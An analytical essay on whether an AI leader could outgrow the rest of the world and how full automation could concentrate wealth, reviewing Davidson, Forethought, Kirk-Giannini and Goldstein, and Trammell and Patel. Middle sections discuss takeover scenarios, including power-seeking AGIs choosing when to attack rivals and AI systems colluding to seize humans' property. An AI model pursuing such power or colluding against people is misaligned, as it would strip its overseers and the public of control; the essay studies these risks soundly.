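One obstacle to outgrowing the rest of the world is trade. If the other countries trade freely with one another, they act as a single economy, so the United States, with 25% of world output, would face a bloc with 75% and fall behind. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks AI could get the leader there, and uses Britain as a precedent. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 72%. The precedent seems weak, because Britain's rise took four centuries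 and left it with only 8% even after it had led the industrial revolution. If American output grew 50% a year and the rest of the world's grew 5%, an eightfold relative rise would take nearly six years.

A bloc of allies could start closer to half of world output. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the version of the essay on the LessWrong forum, gives approximate shares of 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. These add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would fall below half without Australia.

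The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Making computer chips, for example, requires machines from the Dutch company ASML and many other steps carried out in different countries. Davidson replies that a leader could accept a short-term loss. If ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also end trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms.

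This reply depends on everyone losing the same fraction of their output. If a leader with 55% of output lost two thirds of it while the others lost only half of theirs, its share would fall to 45% and the plan would fail. The leader in AI could easily lose more than the others, because AI depends heavily on imported parts.

A third objection is that if 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can then leave the other 25 behind, so cautious people might refuse to start. This seems less serious, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

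### Copying, suppliers and partners

The remaining objection is that followers can copy what a leader has to discover. Davidson finds it fairly convincing, and it is also the point he is most uncertain about. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt existing technology. In AI, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph that made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can train on the outputs of any model for sale and take apart any chip or robot they can buy. They can also catch up through spying and hacking.

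The leader's own companies would also spread the technology because selling it abroad is profitable. Suppose American AI is far ahead. Most of the world's factories, machines, raw materials and manual workers are still outside the United States, and AI is worth much more when combined with them. An American system might therefore show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. The German owners could keep most of the gains if several AI companies compete for the contract, but a sole supplier could charge monopoly prices. In both cases the robots are in Germany, where they can build more robots and the German government can tax them.

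Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The US government, for example, would have to block sales that make Americans richer. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends its chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized the state might also try to outgrow the rest of the world.

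In the comments on the LessWrong version, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, argues that much less effort would be needed, because people spy, take products apart and redesign factories at human speed. If the leader's technology advances 100 times faster than normal, a copy that takes a few months to make will be obsolete by the time it is finished. There would also be fewer secrets to steal once AI systems in a guarded data centre did the research and few or no humans knew the details.

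Davidson replied that AI speeds up copying too, since anyone who copies a product starts with clues that its inventor lacked. That is right if the copier has comparable AI, but the critic was assuming that it doesn't, or that its AI is six months behind during an intelligence explosion. Davidson granted that such a gap might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast, and that Germany might be too slow to catch up with Chinese AI that far ahead.

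So imitation is a strong equaliser only while followers have AI nearly as good as the leader's, as they do at present. Open models trail by months. In public voting reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), four American companies are so close that people would prefer the best one's answer to the fourth's only about 53% of the time. The critic's argument holds only if the gap widens before anyone catches up.

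Suppliers could demand a share of the gains as well. If the leader were six months ahead, ASML could refuse a bad offer and wait to deal with the runner-up. The critic thinks a company with superintelligence could get around this by hacking ASML, buying it, or luring away its staff and suppliers. Davidson doubts it, because ASML keeps important knowledge in people's heads and on machines with no internet connection, and replacing its factories would take months even with much better engineers. But he agrees that ASML would lose most of its bargaining power if the leader could keep everyone else from building superintelligence for years.

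Rivals can also act before they fall too far behind. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either. Nuclear weapons keep a richer country from coercing a poorer one as long as the poorer one can still retaliate after being attacked. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but answered that an economic lead of this size would probably bring technology that could eventually remove the ability to retaliate.

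Rivals' military power seems to be the hardest obstacle to outgrowing the rest of the world peacefully. A country with 90% of world output still wouldn't have a decisive strategic advantage while others could destroy its cities. It would also need to get through the years in which its rivals could see it pulling ahead and still act to stop it. Davidson suggests that a temporary lead could become permanent if the leader claimed resources in space, though that would give rivals another reason to act early.

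### Whether a company could do it alone

Davidson considers a company less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still finds it "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might gain one by automating AI research before anyone else, then using its lead to buy most of the world's computing power, lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its competitors. It would then control almost all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality.

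The company would still own very few factories. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so the company can't buy half of it. Before its monopoly ends, it has to build capital that reproduces itself. If it starts with $1 trillion and has nine months, that capital has to double every month, reaching $512 trillion.

Davidson estimates that capital would double in about a year just after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion grows to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later decided to start counting when the burst of software progress ends, since the company would then have better AI and more experience with robots. In the LessWrong discussion he suggested a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital that doubles monthly at first, then faster. If it kept doubling monthly, the company would reach $16 trillion, or 4% of the present world stock. To reach the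 full $400 trillion in six months, it would have to double its capital about every 17 days on average.

Davidson would still bet on economic grounds against the company outgrowing the rest of the world, though he came to find it more plausible than he first did. His critic thinks there is between a 5% and a 50% chance of superintelligent systems designing and building something like self-replicating nanobots in under three months.

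A company has one advantage over a country. Its managers can refuse trades that help competitors, whereas a democratic government would have to restrain thousands of firms. But the company has to operate on some government's territory, and that government would have strong security reasons to intervene as soon as the company's factories could produce an army.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research yet

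All the fast scenarios need AI to improve AI quickly, and some evidence on this now exists. The most favourable numbers come from the companies themselves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect many of them alongside outside measurements, including some by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems:

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
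|---|---|---|
| Staff's estimate of how much Claude raises their productivity | about 4 times | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | about 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Decisions about AI research | Claude beat humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing used to run coding models internally | up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
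| Technical workers' estimate of their own gains from AI | 1.4 to 2 times | METR |

None of these measures how much faster AI improves. Staff may overestimate how much a tool helps them, lines of code don't measure progress, and OpenAI's figure measures how much the company spends on AI labour, not what it gets in return. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change from chatbots that wrote short snippets to agents that edit entire files. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of the code has become the bottleneck. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes only the coding ten times faster, the whole project goes about 1.8 times faster.

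METR has also tested whether AI agents can do the research. The task was to speed up the training of a small language model, and human volunteers had already made this training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models made only small contributions when they started from a highly optimised version and had up to $10,000 of computing each. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit.

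Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. In their model this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than one:

- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this to 1.
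- The response of research effort to better AI is the quantity they know least about.
- The response of AI capability to better algorithms is about 6.5, measured on Epoch AI's index.

The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

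They roughly estimate the actual figure by spreading the 4-fold gain reported by Anthropic's staff over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. This gives 9% a point, well short of 15%, even though they think the 4-fold gain is very likely too high. The same calculation with METR's survey gives 2% to 4%, though that survey covers technical workers in general, not just AI researchers.

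The estimate is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may contribute more per point than early ones did. Cunningham and colleagues say the figure is probably rising. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. So the evidence counts against an intelligence explosion having already begun, but it is much less informative about 2028.

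If AI did begin to speed up its own development, the acceleration might stop early. If training has two necessary parts that cost the same and AI can improve only one of them, even making that part free would only halve the total cost. Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they help, so a leader with excellent software would still have to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow skills such as coding and mathematics, where computers can easily check the results. That could give a company a huge lead on benchmarks without anything like 50% growth in its output of goods and services.

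Secrecy might also slow a leader down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) is another theoretical model of this feedback, in which improvements shared between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. A leader that cut itself off to protect its discoveries could then lose the acceleration it was counting on. This is close to Hanson's view, but the argument fails if one project is strong enough to take off by itself.

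### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) reaches a single ruler without requiring anyone to outgrow the world over many years. It is a short research note that Forethought describes as work in progress. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If alignment is achievable, the first project to build AGI has to decide whose instructions the AGI will follow. By default that will be the project's own governing board, which would then control the AGI and the systems it goes on to build.
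2. If there is a large enough intelligence explosion, AGI quickly leads to superintelligence.
3. Unless others quickly stop it, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate over 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence.
4. At that point the project decides what happens next. It can give power back to others, but only if it chooses to.

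The first step assumes that the people formally in charge stay in charge. Forethought says a chief executive could outwit or ignore the board, which would concentrate power further. Outsiders could also intervene at this stage. A government could require AI systems to obey the law rather than their owners when the two conflict, and inspect the systems before they became powerful. There may be little time to do this, but a project that has only just built AGI still depends on electricity, chips and staff that others can withhold.

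Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, and says that nobody can yet rule out one that is very fast, sustained and concentrated. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but the argument that one company or country could outgrow the rest of the world needs all three properties. A fast explosion that stalls after a few months leaves others time to catch up, and one that depends on outside chipmakers gives those chipmakers some influence over it.

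The third step seems the weakest. It depends on better technology turning into control almost immediately, but factories, armies and defences against nuclear missiles take time to build. Persuasion, sabotage or cyberattacks would be faster because they need little physical capital, and they may well work against a company or a small state. Disarming several nuclear powers at once, with no failures, is far harder, and trying it without near certainty of success would be reckless.

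Forethought says that whether an AI project could become a world government depends on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to succeed, because the state it operates in starts with far more force and can take it over. If a single government ran the project, other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they got access to the AI. An international consortium would be harder to stop, because it could include the entire chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful opponents outside.

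The fourth step mostly follows from the first three. But a world government needn't be a dictatorship. Forethought favours a coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares and an agreement to renegotiate the arrangement after some years. If members kept real power over the project, decisions would remain much more widely shared than under one chief executive, even with only one centre of force in the world. It is doubtful that they could keep that power if a single country hosts the data centres and the staff.

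### When rival AGIs fight or coexist

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein offer a way to work out whether a lead is long enough to matter. In their draft on what they call the polarity problem, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether a world with power-seeking AGIs ends up with one superintelligence or several. Their basic model has three quantities: the time the leader needs to prepare an attack (*AT*), the time the second AGI needs to prepare a defence (*DT*), and the lag before the second one gets started (*LT*). The leader wins if

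*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

The follower can lose even when defending is quicker than attacking, because it starts late. If the attack takes about 6 days, the defence takes 3 and the follower is 60 days behind, the leader almost certainly wins. If the attack takes about 30 days and the follower is 15 days behind, the leader has only about a 0.3% chance of winning, given a few days of uncertainty about each quantity.

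In this model, outgrowing the world can be treated as a very slow attack. A country with a six-month lead that needs three years to pass half of world output succeeds only if its rivals take more than two and a half years to respond. A company that needs 13 years succeeds only if its rivals take more than 12. A cyberattack that permanently disables a rival's AI might take days, in which case a lag of a few months would be decisive.

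Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the leader choose whether to attack. If *p* is its chance of winning, it attacks when

*p* > (value of peace − value of a failed attack) / (value of victory − value of a failed attack).

Suppose the leader values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 60%. If profitable trade raises the value of peace to 90, the chance must be at least 90%. Severe retaliation also raises the required chance, by making failure worse. If failure would leave the leader almost as well off as peace, even a small chance is enough.

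More rivals make attacking less attractive, because the leader has to defeat all of them and an AGI that isn't sure it is the leader may prefer to spend its time on defence. A leader with a 92% chance of beating each of five rivals would have about a 66% chance of beating them all if the contests were independent. Its chance would be higher if all five shared a software flaw.

The model leaves out bargaining, based on an argument from the political scientist James Fearon. Even when fighting is wasteful, two sides may fail to make a deal because they can hide their strength or can't commit to keeping their word. A leader whose advantage grows every month has good reason to break a promise later. This is a serious problem, but the model's assumptions also make a fight more likely. Its AGIs all seek power, and a successful attack permanently disables a rival. Companies and governments usually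 have customers, voters or allies who would punish an attack, and they can rarely remove a major rival permanently.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on decentralised technology, argues that people dismiss futures with many powerful actors too quickly. Much of it concerns which future is safer. Its case for likelihood is a checklist that it calls highly speculative, but several items bear directly on whether a leader could pull away:

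- Many specialised AI systems might do AI research together, so that no single general system holds all the relevant ability.
- More efficient models and chips could let small actors do more with less computing power, although scaling still favours large data centres.
- Export controls could split the world into separate AI efforts, as China's DeepSeek illustrates, while nationalisation could merge the efforts within one country.
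- If AGI takes longer to arrive, small actors have more time to catch up and the benefits of open models have more time to accumulate.

The post also warns that the prospect of one side taking over could provoke a rival to strike first. This makes a lasting singleton less likely, since the takeover attempt might fail, but a war between nuclear powers would be very unlikely to leave a healthy world with widely shared power. Specialisation is a better reason for optimism. If valuable abilities stay scattered among many firms, a leader has to trade to get them, and its partners can use what they earn to build their own abilities. That protection would weaken if one general system became better than all the specialists at everything they sell.

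## Wealth when machines can do all the work

Ownership could also become concentrated slowly, through ordinary saving and investment, without any company or country getting far ahead of the others. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, wealth becomes more concentrated with each generation because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. In his account, only shocks such as wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt the process. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell (Stanford University and Epoch AI) and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

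Trammell and Patel claim that if machines can fully replace workers and nobody taxes capital heavily, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when the change happened, or to their heirs, specifically those in either group who save the most and invest for the long run. People might still work after full automation, even for very high wages. Trammell and Patel don't predict when this will happen.

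### Why saving by the rich used to help workers

A worker with no hammer gains a lot from the first one and very little from the third. Capital in general, meaning everything productive apart from labour, has worked in much the same way. When the rich accumulate more of it, each hour of work earns more and each machine earns less, because there aren't enough people to make good use of all the machines. If returns fall faster than the stock of capital grows, capital owners as a group earn less than before.

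Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = (*aK*^*p* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*p*)^(1/*p*), where *p* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

*Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *a* is the weight on capital. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how readily firms swap one input for the other. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, *σ* is 0.5. If they use 20% more, it is 2. When each input earns what its last unit adds to output, the part of total income that goes to capital owners is

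capital share = *aK*^*p* / (*aK*^*p* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*p*).

If *σ* is below 1, *p* is negative and accumulating capital lowers its share. If *σ* is above 1, accumulating capital raises its share, and economists call capital and labour gross substitutes. Suppose the weight on capital is one third, and an economy that starts with one unit of each input ends up with 100 times as much capital per worker:

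| | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | falls from 33% to about 0.5% | rises from 33% to about 83% |
| Output | 1.5 times as large | 16 times as large |
| Total income of capital owners | down about 98% | 40 times as large |
| Wages | 2.2 times as high | 4 times as high |

Wages rise in both cases, and they rise more in the case where workers lose most of their share of income.

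The evidence that *σ* has been below 1 is fairly strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been easy to substitute for labour, at least in the United States. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) cites ranges for *σ* of 0.4 to 0.6 from an earlier survey and 0.5 to 0.7 from a recent study of manufacturing. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.

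Trammell and Patel add two less direct arguments. Inventors mostly look for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is the bottleneck. If a firm had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could each do one worker's job, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better. And if capital could already produce things without workers, each improvement in machines could permanently speed up growth, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

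All this evidence comes from economies in which machines needed people to run them, so it can't settle what happens once they don't. Trammell and Patel base their case for the future on the meaning of full automation. If robots can do whatever workers do, including building more robots, they stay useful however few workers there are.

### Whether labour's share would vanish

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts most of this but denies that it takes the capital share to 100%. He points out that people keep accumulating capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting. Fast progress makes workers easier to replace, but it also makes last year's machines obsolete. If advanced hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want another 3% for waiting, machines have to keep earning 33% a year as more are added.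 Otherwise accumulation stops at some point, perhaps with a capital share of 70% or 80%.

This constraint matters in the example with *σ* = 2, where the return on capital keeps falling towards a third of its starting level. Bond and Kremens's figures for the United States imply a return of about 11% before depreciation, while depreciation and impatience together come to about 6%. With these numbers, people would stop adding capital once they had about eight times as much per worker as today, and the capital share would settle at about 59%.

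So machines have to become much more productive, as well as better at replacing people. The disagreement over whether they will is as much about engineering as economics. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5% after full automation. If Davidson is right that machines could double their number in about a year just after AGI, they would easily exceed Albrecht's 33%, at least until land, energy or minerals ran short.

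Bond and Kremens ask what happens if automation approaches every task without ever quite finishing. In their model, a fraction *θ* of the remaining human tasks becomes automatable each year. The tasks are complements, so the ones that only people can do become more valuable as machines make everything else plentiful. At the same time, workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Labour's share must eventually vanish if

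*θ*/(1 − *σ*) > *A* − *δ* − *ρ*,

where *A* is what a unit of capital would produce if machines did everything, *δ* is depreciation and *ρ* is impatience. The right-hand side reflects how strongly capital accumulates. Perhaps surprisingly, faster accumulation protects workers here, because it raises the value of whatever machines can't yet do.

For the United States, Bond and Kremens put the right-hand side at 4.8% or more. They put *θ* at about 0.9%, based on the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will disrupt about 5% of GDP in ten years. If *σ* is 0.5, the left-hand side is then 1.8%. They conclude that automation is currently too slow to eliminate labour's share, and estimate that it would settle at no less than 8.5% to 18%, down from about 60% now. They call the exercise highly speculative.

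The margin isn't very reassuring. With *σ* at 0.5, the condition could hold once *θ* passed 2.4%, which means machines taking over tasks worth about 13% of GDP in the first ten years instead of 5%, and continuing at that pace. AI that could do most office work would probably exceed this. Even in the favourable outcome, where labour's share is stable, workers' consumption in this model keeps pace with the economy but in the long run they own no capital.

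Labour's share of income can also vanish even if machines never take every job. In *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (2021), Ray and Mookherjee describe workers who keep moving into sectors where people still have an advantage. But unless people spend a growing share of their budgets on those sectors as they get richer, demand there will grow more slowly than the economy.

Much therefore depends on how much people will pay for something because a person made it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, discusses the relational sector, in which human contact is part of what the customer buys, as something that might stay scarce. Trammell and Patel's argument can hold even if some of these jobs survive, as long as customers find the machine version a tolerable substitute and don't move most of their spending to the human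 one. Governments could also reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, quotes research showing that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" might keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

For the first few decades, Albrecht's intermediate outcome seems more likely than capital receiving 100% of income. But even if capital's share were 80%, most income would still go to the owners of capital.

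### Who would own the machines

In the United States, wealth is far more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) says the poorer half of households hold less than 3% of wealth and the richest 0.1% hold 15%.

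If everyone held the same mix of assets, full automation would push the income Gini up to about 0.75, since all income would come from wealth. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect an even higher Gini than 0.75, because poorer people tend to own assets that would gain less from automation. The poorer half of Americans hold around half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. A cheap house has no role in making robots or chips. Much of its value comes from being near other people, which matters less if nobody commutes to work, and the land under it may be worth little. For comparison, the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

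Shares in companies are the assets that automation would make more productive. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of the public stock that households held, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6% and the bottom half owned 1%. The average household in the top 1% owned about 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half. These figures imply a Gini coefficient of 0.9, and Trammell and Patel think the true coefficient is well above that, since ownership within the top 1% is also very unequal.

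Private companies are even harder for ordinary people to invest in. Their share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in ideas and unfinished technology, which outsiders can't easily judge and the company doesn't want to publish. Only large investors can afford to investigate. Trammell and Patel expect this trend to continue, and add that a company would have little reason to go public if a few people already held almost all the money. But AI might also help ordinary people invest, by making companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

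The companies that build AI may not profit the most from it. Railways enriched the people who shipped goods on them more than the railway owners, and Trammell and Patel expect most of the profits from AI to go to the owners of whatever complements it. They don't try to identify these owners. This uncertainty makes it harder to predict which billionaires would gain the most, but it doesn't help people who own only a house.

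### How unequal saving widens the gap

Suppose capital earns 20% a year and two families live entirely on their investments. One saves 90% of its income, so its wealth grows by 18% a year. The other saves 60%, so its wealth grows by 12%. After 50 years, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's has grown about 14-fold ((1.18/1.12)^50), though both families are more than 200 times richer than when they started.

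The effect depends heavily on the return. Suppose a group of high savers starts with 15% of all wealth, like the richest 0.1% of American households, and everyone else saves 60%. The formula for how long a fast-growing country takes to reach half of world output also works for this group:

| Return on capital | Widening of the ratio in 50 years | Time to go from 15% to half | Time to go from 0.1% to half |
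|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2-fold | 120 years | 478 years |
| 20% | 14-fold | 33 years | 132 years |
| 100% | about 5,400-fold | 10 years | 40 years |

The richest 0.1% of American households number well over 100,000, so even the middle row describes a much broader elite than a coup would produce. Wealth would take much longer to concentrate among a few dozen owners, unless returns were extremely high or the very richest also earned more on each dollar. The very richest already earn more, according to a study cited by Bond and Kremens, which found that within bonds and similar assets, the top 0.01% of Americans earned returns almost three percentage points higher than the bottom 99.9%.

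Until now, this process has been slower because founders with good ideas take business from old fortunes, and young people save from their wages until they catch up with their elders. Neither would happen if AI systems were the entrepreneurs and nobody earned much from work. Heirs could still squander a fortune, but Trammell and Patel expect families to prevent this with trusts, perhaps with AI trustees. A family that did spend everything could never earn it back.

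Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up with the wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, the people who come close to following the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising the long-run growth of wealth, will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end. People who take too little risk fall behind, and those who take too much eventually go broke.

Poor countries would have the same difficulty as poor families. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had many workers who became much more productive with imported machines and methods. If machines don't need workers, that advantage disappears, and each country's relative income per person stays roughly proportional to the capital it began with. Countries with the right natural resources could do better, as the Gulf states are doing by attracting data centres. But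 natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's.

This makes the argument more worrying for the world as a whole than for rich countries. An American without savings could at least vote for a share of American capital, which a Nigerian can't do.

### Whether the owners would still be people

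Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows easily from their assumptions but doubts the assumptions. In *Dos Capital*, he asks why human property rights would survive the arrival of systems much more capable than their owners. If AI systems may own property, the ones told to maximise their returns will become richer than human investors, who are slower and must spend some of their money on food. If they may not, they will struggle to do business, and an economy that depends on them will work badly. He also thinks AI systems could agree to respect one another's property while taking humans' property. Groups that had wealth but little power have often lost their wealth this way.

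A reader's reply to the essay describes a less obvious way people could lose their wealth. Fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, which AI systems will understand sooner than people do. Human investors would then keep buying the old kinds, and even an index fund might not include the new ones in time. To avoid this, a human owner can hire an AI adviser, as Trammell and Patel assume everyone will. That works if the adviser is aligned and doesn't mainly serve the company that built it.

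These objections don't make a distributed future any more likely. If human property rights fail, people with modest savings and billionaires both lose their wealth. That would be worse than Trammell and Patel's forecast, in which many people keep what they own but their share of total wealth shrinks.

### When a small share is enough

Trammell and Patel distinguish relative from absolute poverty. They predict that most people will own a vanishing share of the world, though most people could still be much richer than today. In Bond and Kremens's model, workers' consumption grows without limit even when their share of income goes to zero.

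World output is now about $14,000 per person a year, so sharing 5% of it equally would give each person roughly $700 a year. If output per person grew 100-fold, the same 5% would give each person about $70,000. Mowshowitz would happily accept a world in which he had 1,000 times his present wealth and others owned galaxies. By Mowshowitz's account, Patel thinks that kind of inequality would be hard to justify.

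But people with no capital don't automatically gain from growth, and falling prices don't help a person with no income. Someone whose work is worth less than the cost of their food would have to live on savings, taxes paid by others, or charity. Mowshowitz makes this point against people who expect markets alone to provide for everyone.

Large fortunes also buy influence, which Mowshowitz considers the best reason to worry about inequality. Influence also matters more than envy to whether control is widely shared or held by a few. Someone who owned a millionth of a galaxy could be free and comfortable, but not if the owner of the rest could buy the government that protects that person's share.

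### Taxing capital

Like Piketty, Trammell and Patel mainly propose a high and progressive tax on capital in every country. The tax wouldn't have to be confiscatory. If the family that saves 90% paid a third of its income in tax, the family that saves 60% paid nothing, and neither changed its saving habits, their wealth would grow at the same rate whatever the return. The tax would keep the gap from widening but wouldn't close it.

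Albrecht objects that the rich might not end up bearing a tax on capital. Suppose savers insist on 5% a year after tax and the government takes half of their return. They will invest less until machines are scarce enough to earn 10% before tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so wages fall. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the capital stock shrinks when governments tax it. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still consume it.

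This is a good argument about the transition, when most people still live on wages, but it is much weaker once there are hardly any wages left to lose. It also leaves out what the government does with the revenue. Workers can lose some pay and still come out ahead if they receive that revenue, though the economy will grow more slowly.

Suppose, in Bond and Kremens's model, that automation is fast enough to make labour's share of income vanish, capital earns 40% a year, and depreciation and impatience take 12 points of that. Taxing capital to give workers a fifth of all income would slow the growth of their consumption by about 29%. Slowing automation until wages made up a fifth of income would slow that growth by about 51%, if *σ* is 0.5. Taxing capital is clearly better than slowing automation, but it would still reduce consumption growth enough that a country would be tempted to leave the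 taxing to other countries.

Tax competition seems a harder problem than the size of the tax. Today an investor who wants to leave a high-tax country needs to find another with skilled workers. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, including, eventually, international waters and space. Capital could also move faster if returns were higher. An investor who has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes, would have twice as much there as in the other after around a decade at a 5% return, or after a year or less at a 100% return.

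Large countries can put pressure on tax havens. In 2010 the United States broke Swiss banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that didn't report their American customers. Mowshowitz thinks the major powers could use similar pressure to enforce a wealth tax, since capital controls exist and weaker governments usually give in. Trammell and Patel are less confident, because a haven that attracted most of the world's robots would no longer be weak. They have a "tenuous hope" that AI could help governments detect cheating and commit to punishing it.

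How governments design a tax also affects which capital it covers. A tax based on where owners live covers their factories abroad but misses foreign-owned factories at home. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, finds that this is the main difficulty for countries that pay foreigners for automation, because ownership gradually moves abroad, where their wealth taxes don't apply. Such a country would have to tax the machines where they are located and risk losing them, or agree with the owners' governments to share the revenue, though the countries with the most owners have the least reason to agree.

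Inheritance taxes might discourage saving less than other taxes do. People seem to care more about their own future spending than about their heirs', and around half of what they leave is money they had saved for themselves but hadn't spent when they died. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. Mowshowitz replies that an inheritance tax raises nothing if rich people, or AI owners, stop dying. Trusts and foundations don't die either, so the tax would need a rule that taxed them once a generation.

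Other taxes avoid some of these drawbacks but do less to prevent concentrated ownership. Land and minerals can't move abroad to escape a tax, but taxing them can't raise more than they earn, currently about 5% of income. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, doesn't discourage saving or investment. In an interest-driven economy, it could keep everyone fed indefinitely while a few people came to own all the capital. Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year. Mowshowitz thinks this would mostly cause waste, and it is hard to see how a tax office would tell spending from investment.

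All these taxes work only if governments can still collect them from the people who own the machines, and voters may or may not be able to ensure that.

### Giving people shares

The alternative to taxing owners every year is to make more people owners. A government could hold company shares in a public fund and pay residents some of the income, as Alaska does with money from oil. To work under full automation, the fund would have to buy shares in the companies that will succeed, including privately held ones, before everyone expects them to. If it bought later, the price would already reflect their expected success. The government could avoid this by demanding shares in return for permits, electricity or public research.

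The fund would also have to save as large a share of its income as the richest families do. Suppose it starts with a fifth of all capital and pays out 40% of its income, while private owners save 90% of theirs, and both earn 20% a year. After 50 years, the fund's share would be less than 2%. To keep its share, it could pay out only a tenth of its income, or 2% of its assets a year. Voters might reasonably prefer the larger payments, since the fund would still grow to almost 300 times its original size. It would then be a way to prevent poverty, but ownership of most things would pass to other people.

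A public fund also gives whoever runs it many votes at company meetings. If it grew to own most of the economy, citizens would share the income while a few officials controlled the capital. Trammell and Patel observe that an economy in which the state owns everything could still have competing AI entrepreneurs and needn't be centrally planned. That answers the usual objection about efficiency, but the officials would still control everything. Giving each citizen a personal account, with votes attached to the shares, would spread control more widely. The accounts would need a limit on how fast people could sell or borrow against them, because anyone who emptied theirs would have no wages to rebuild it.

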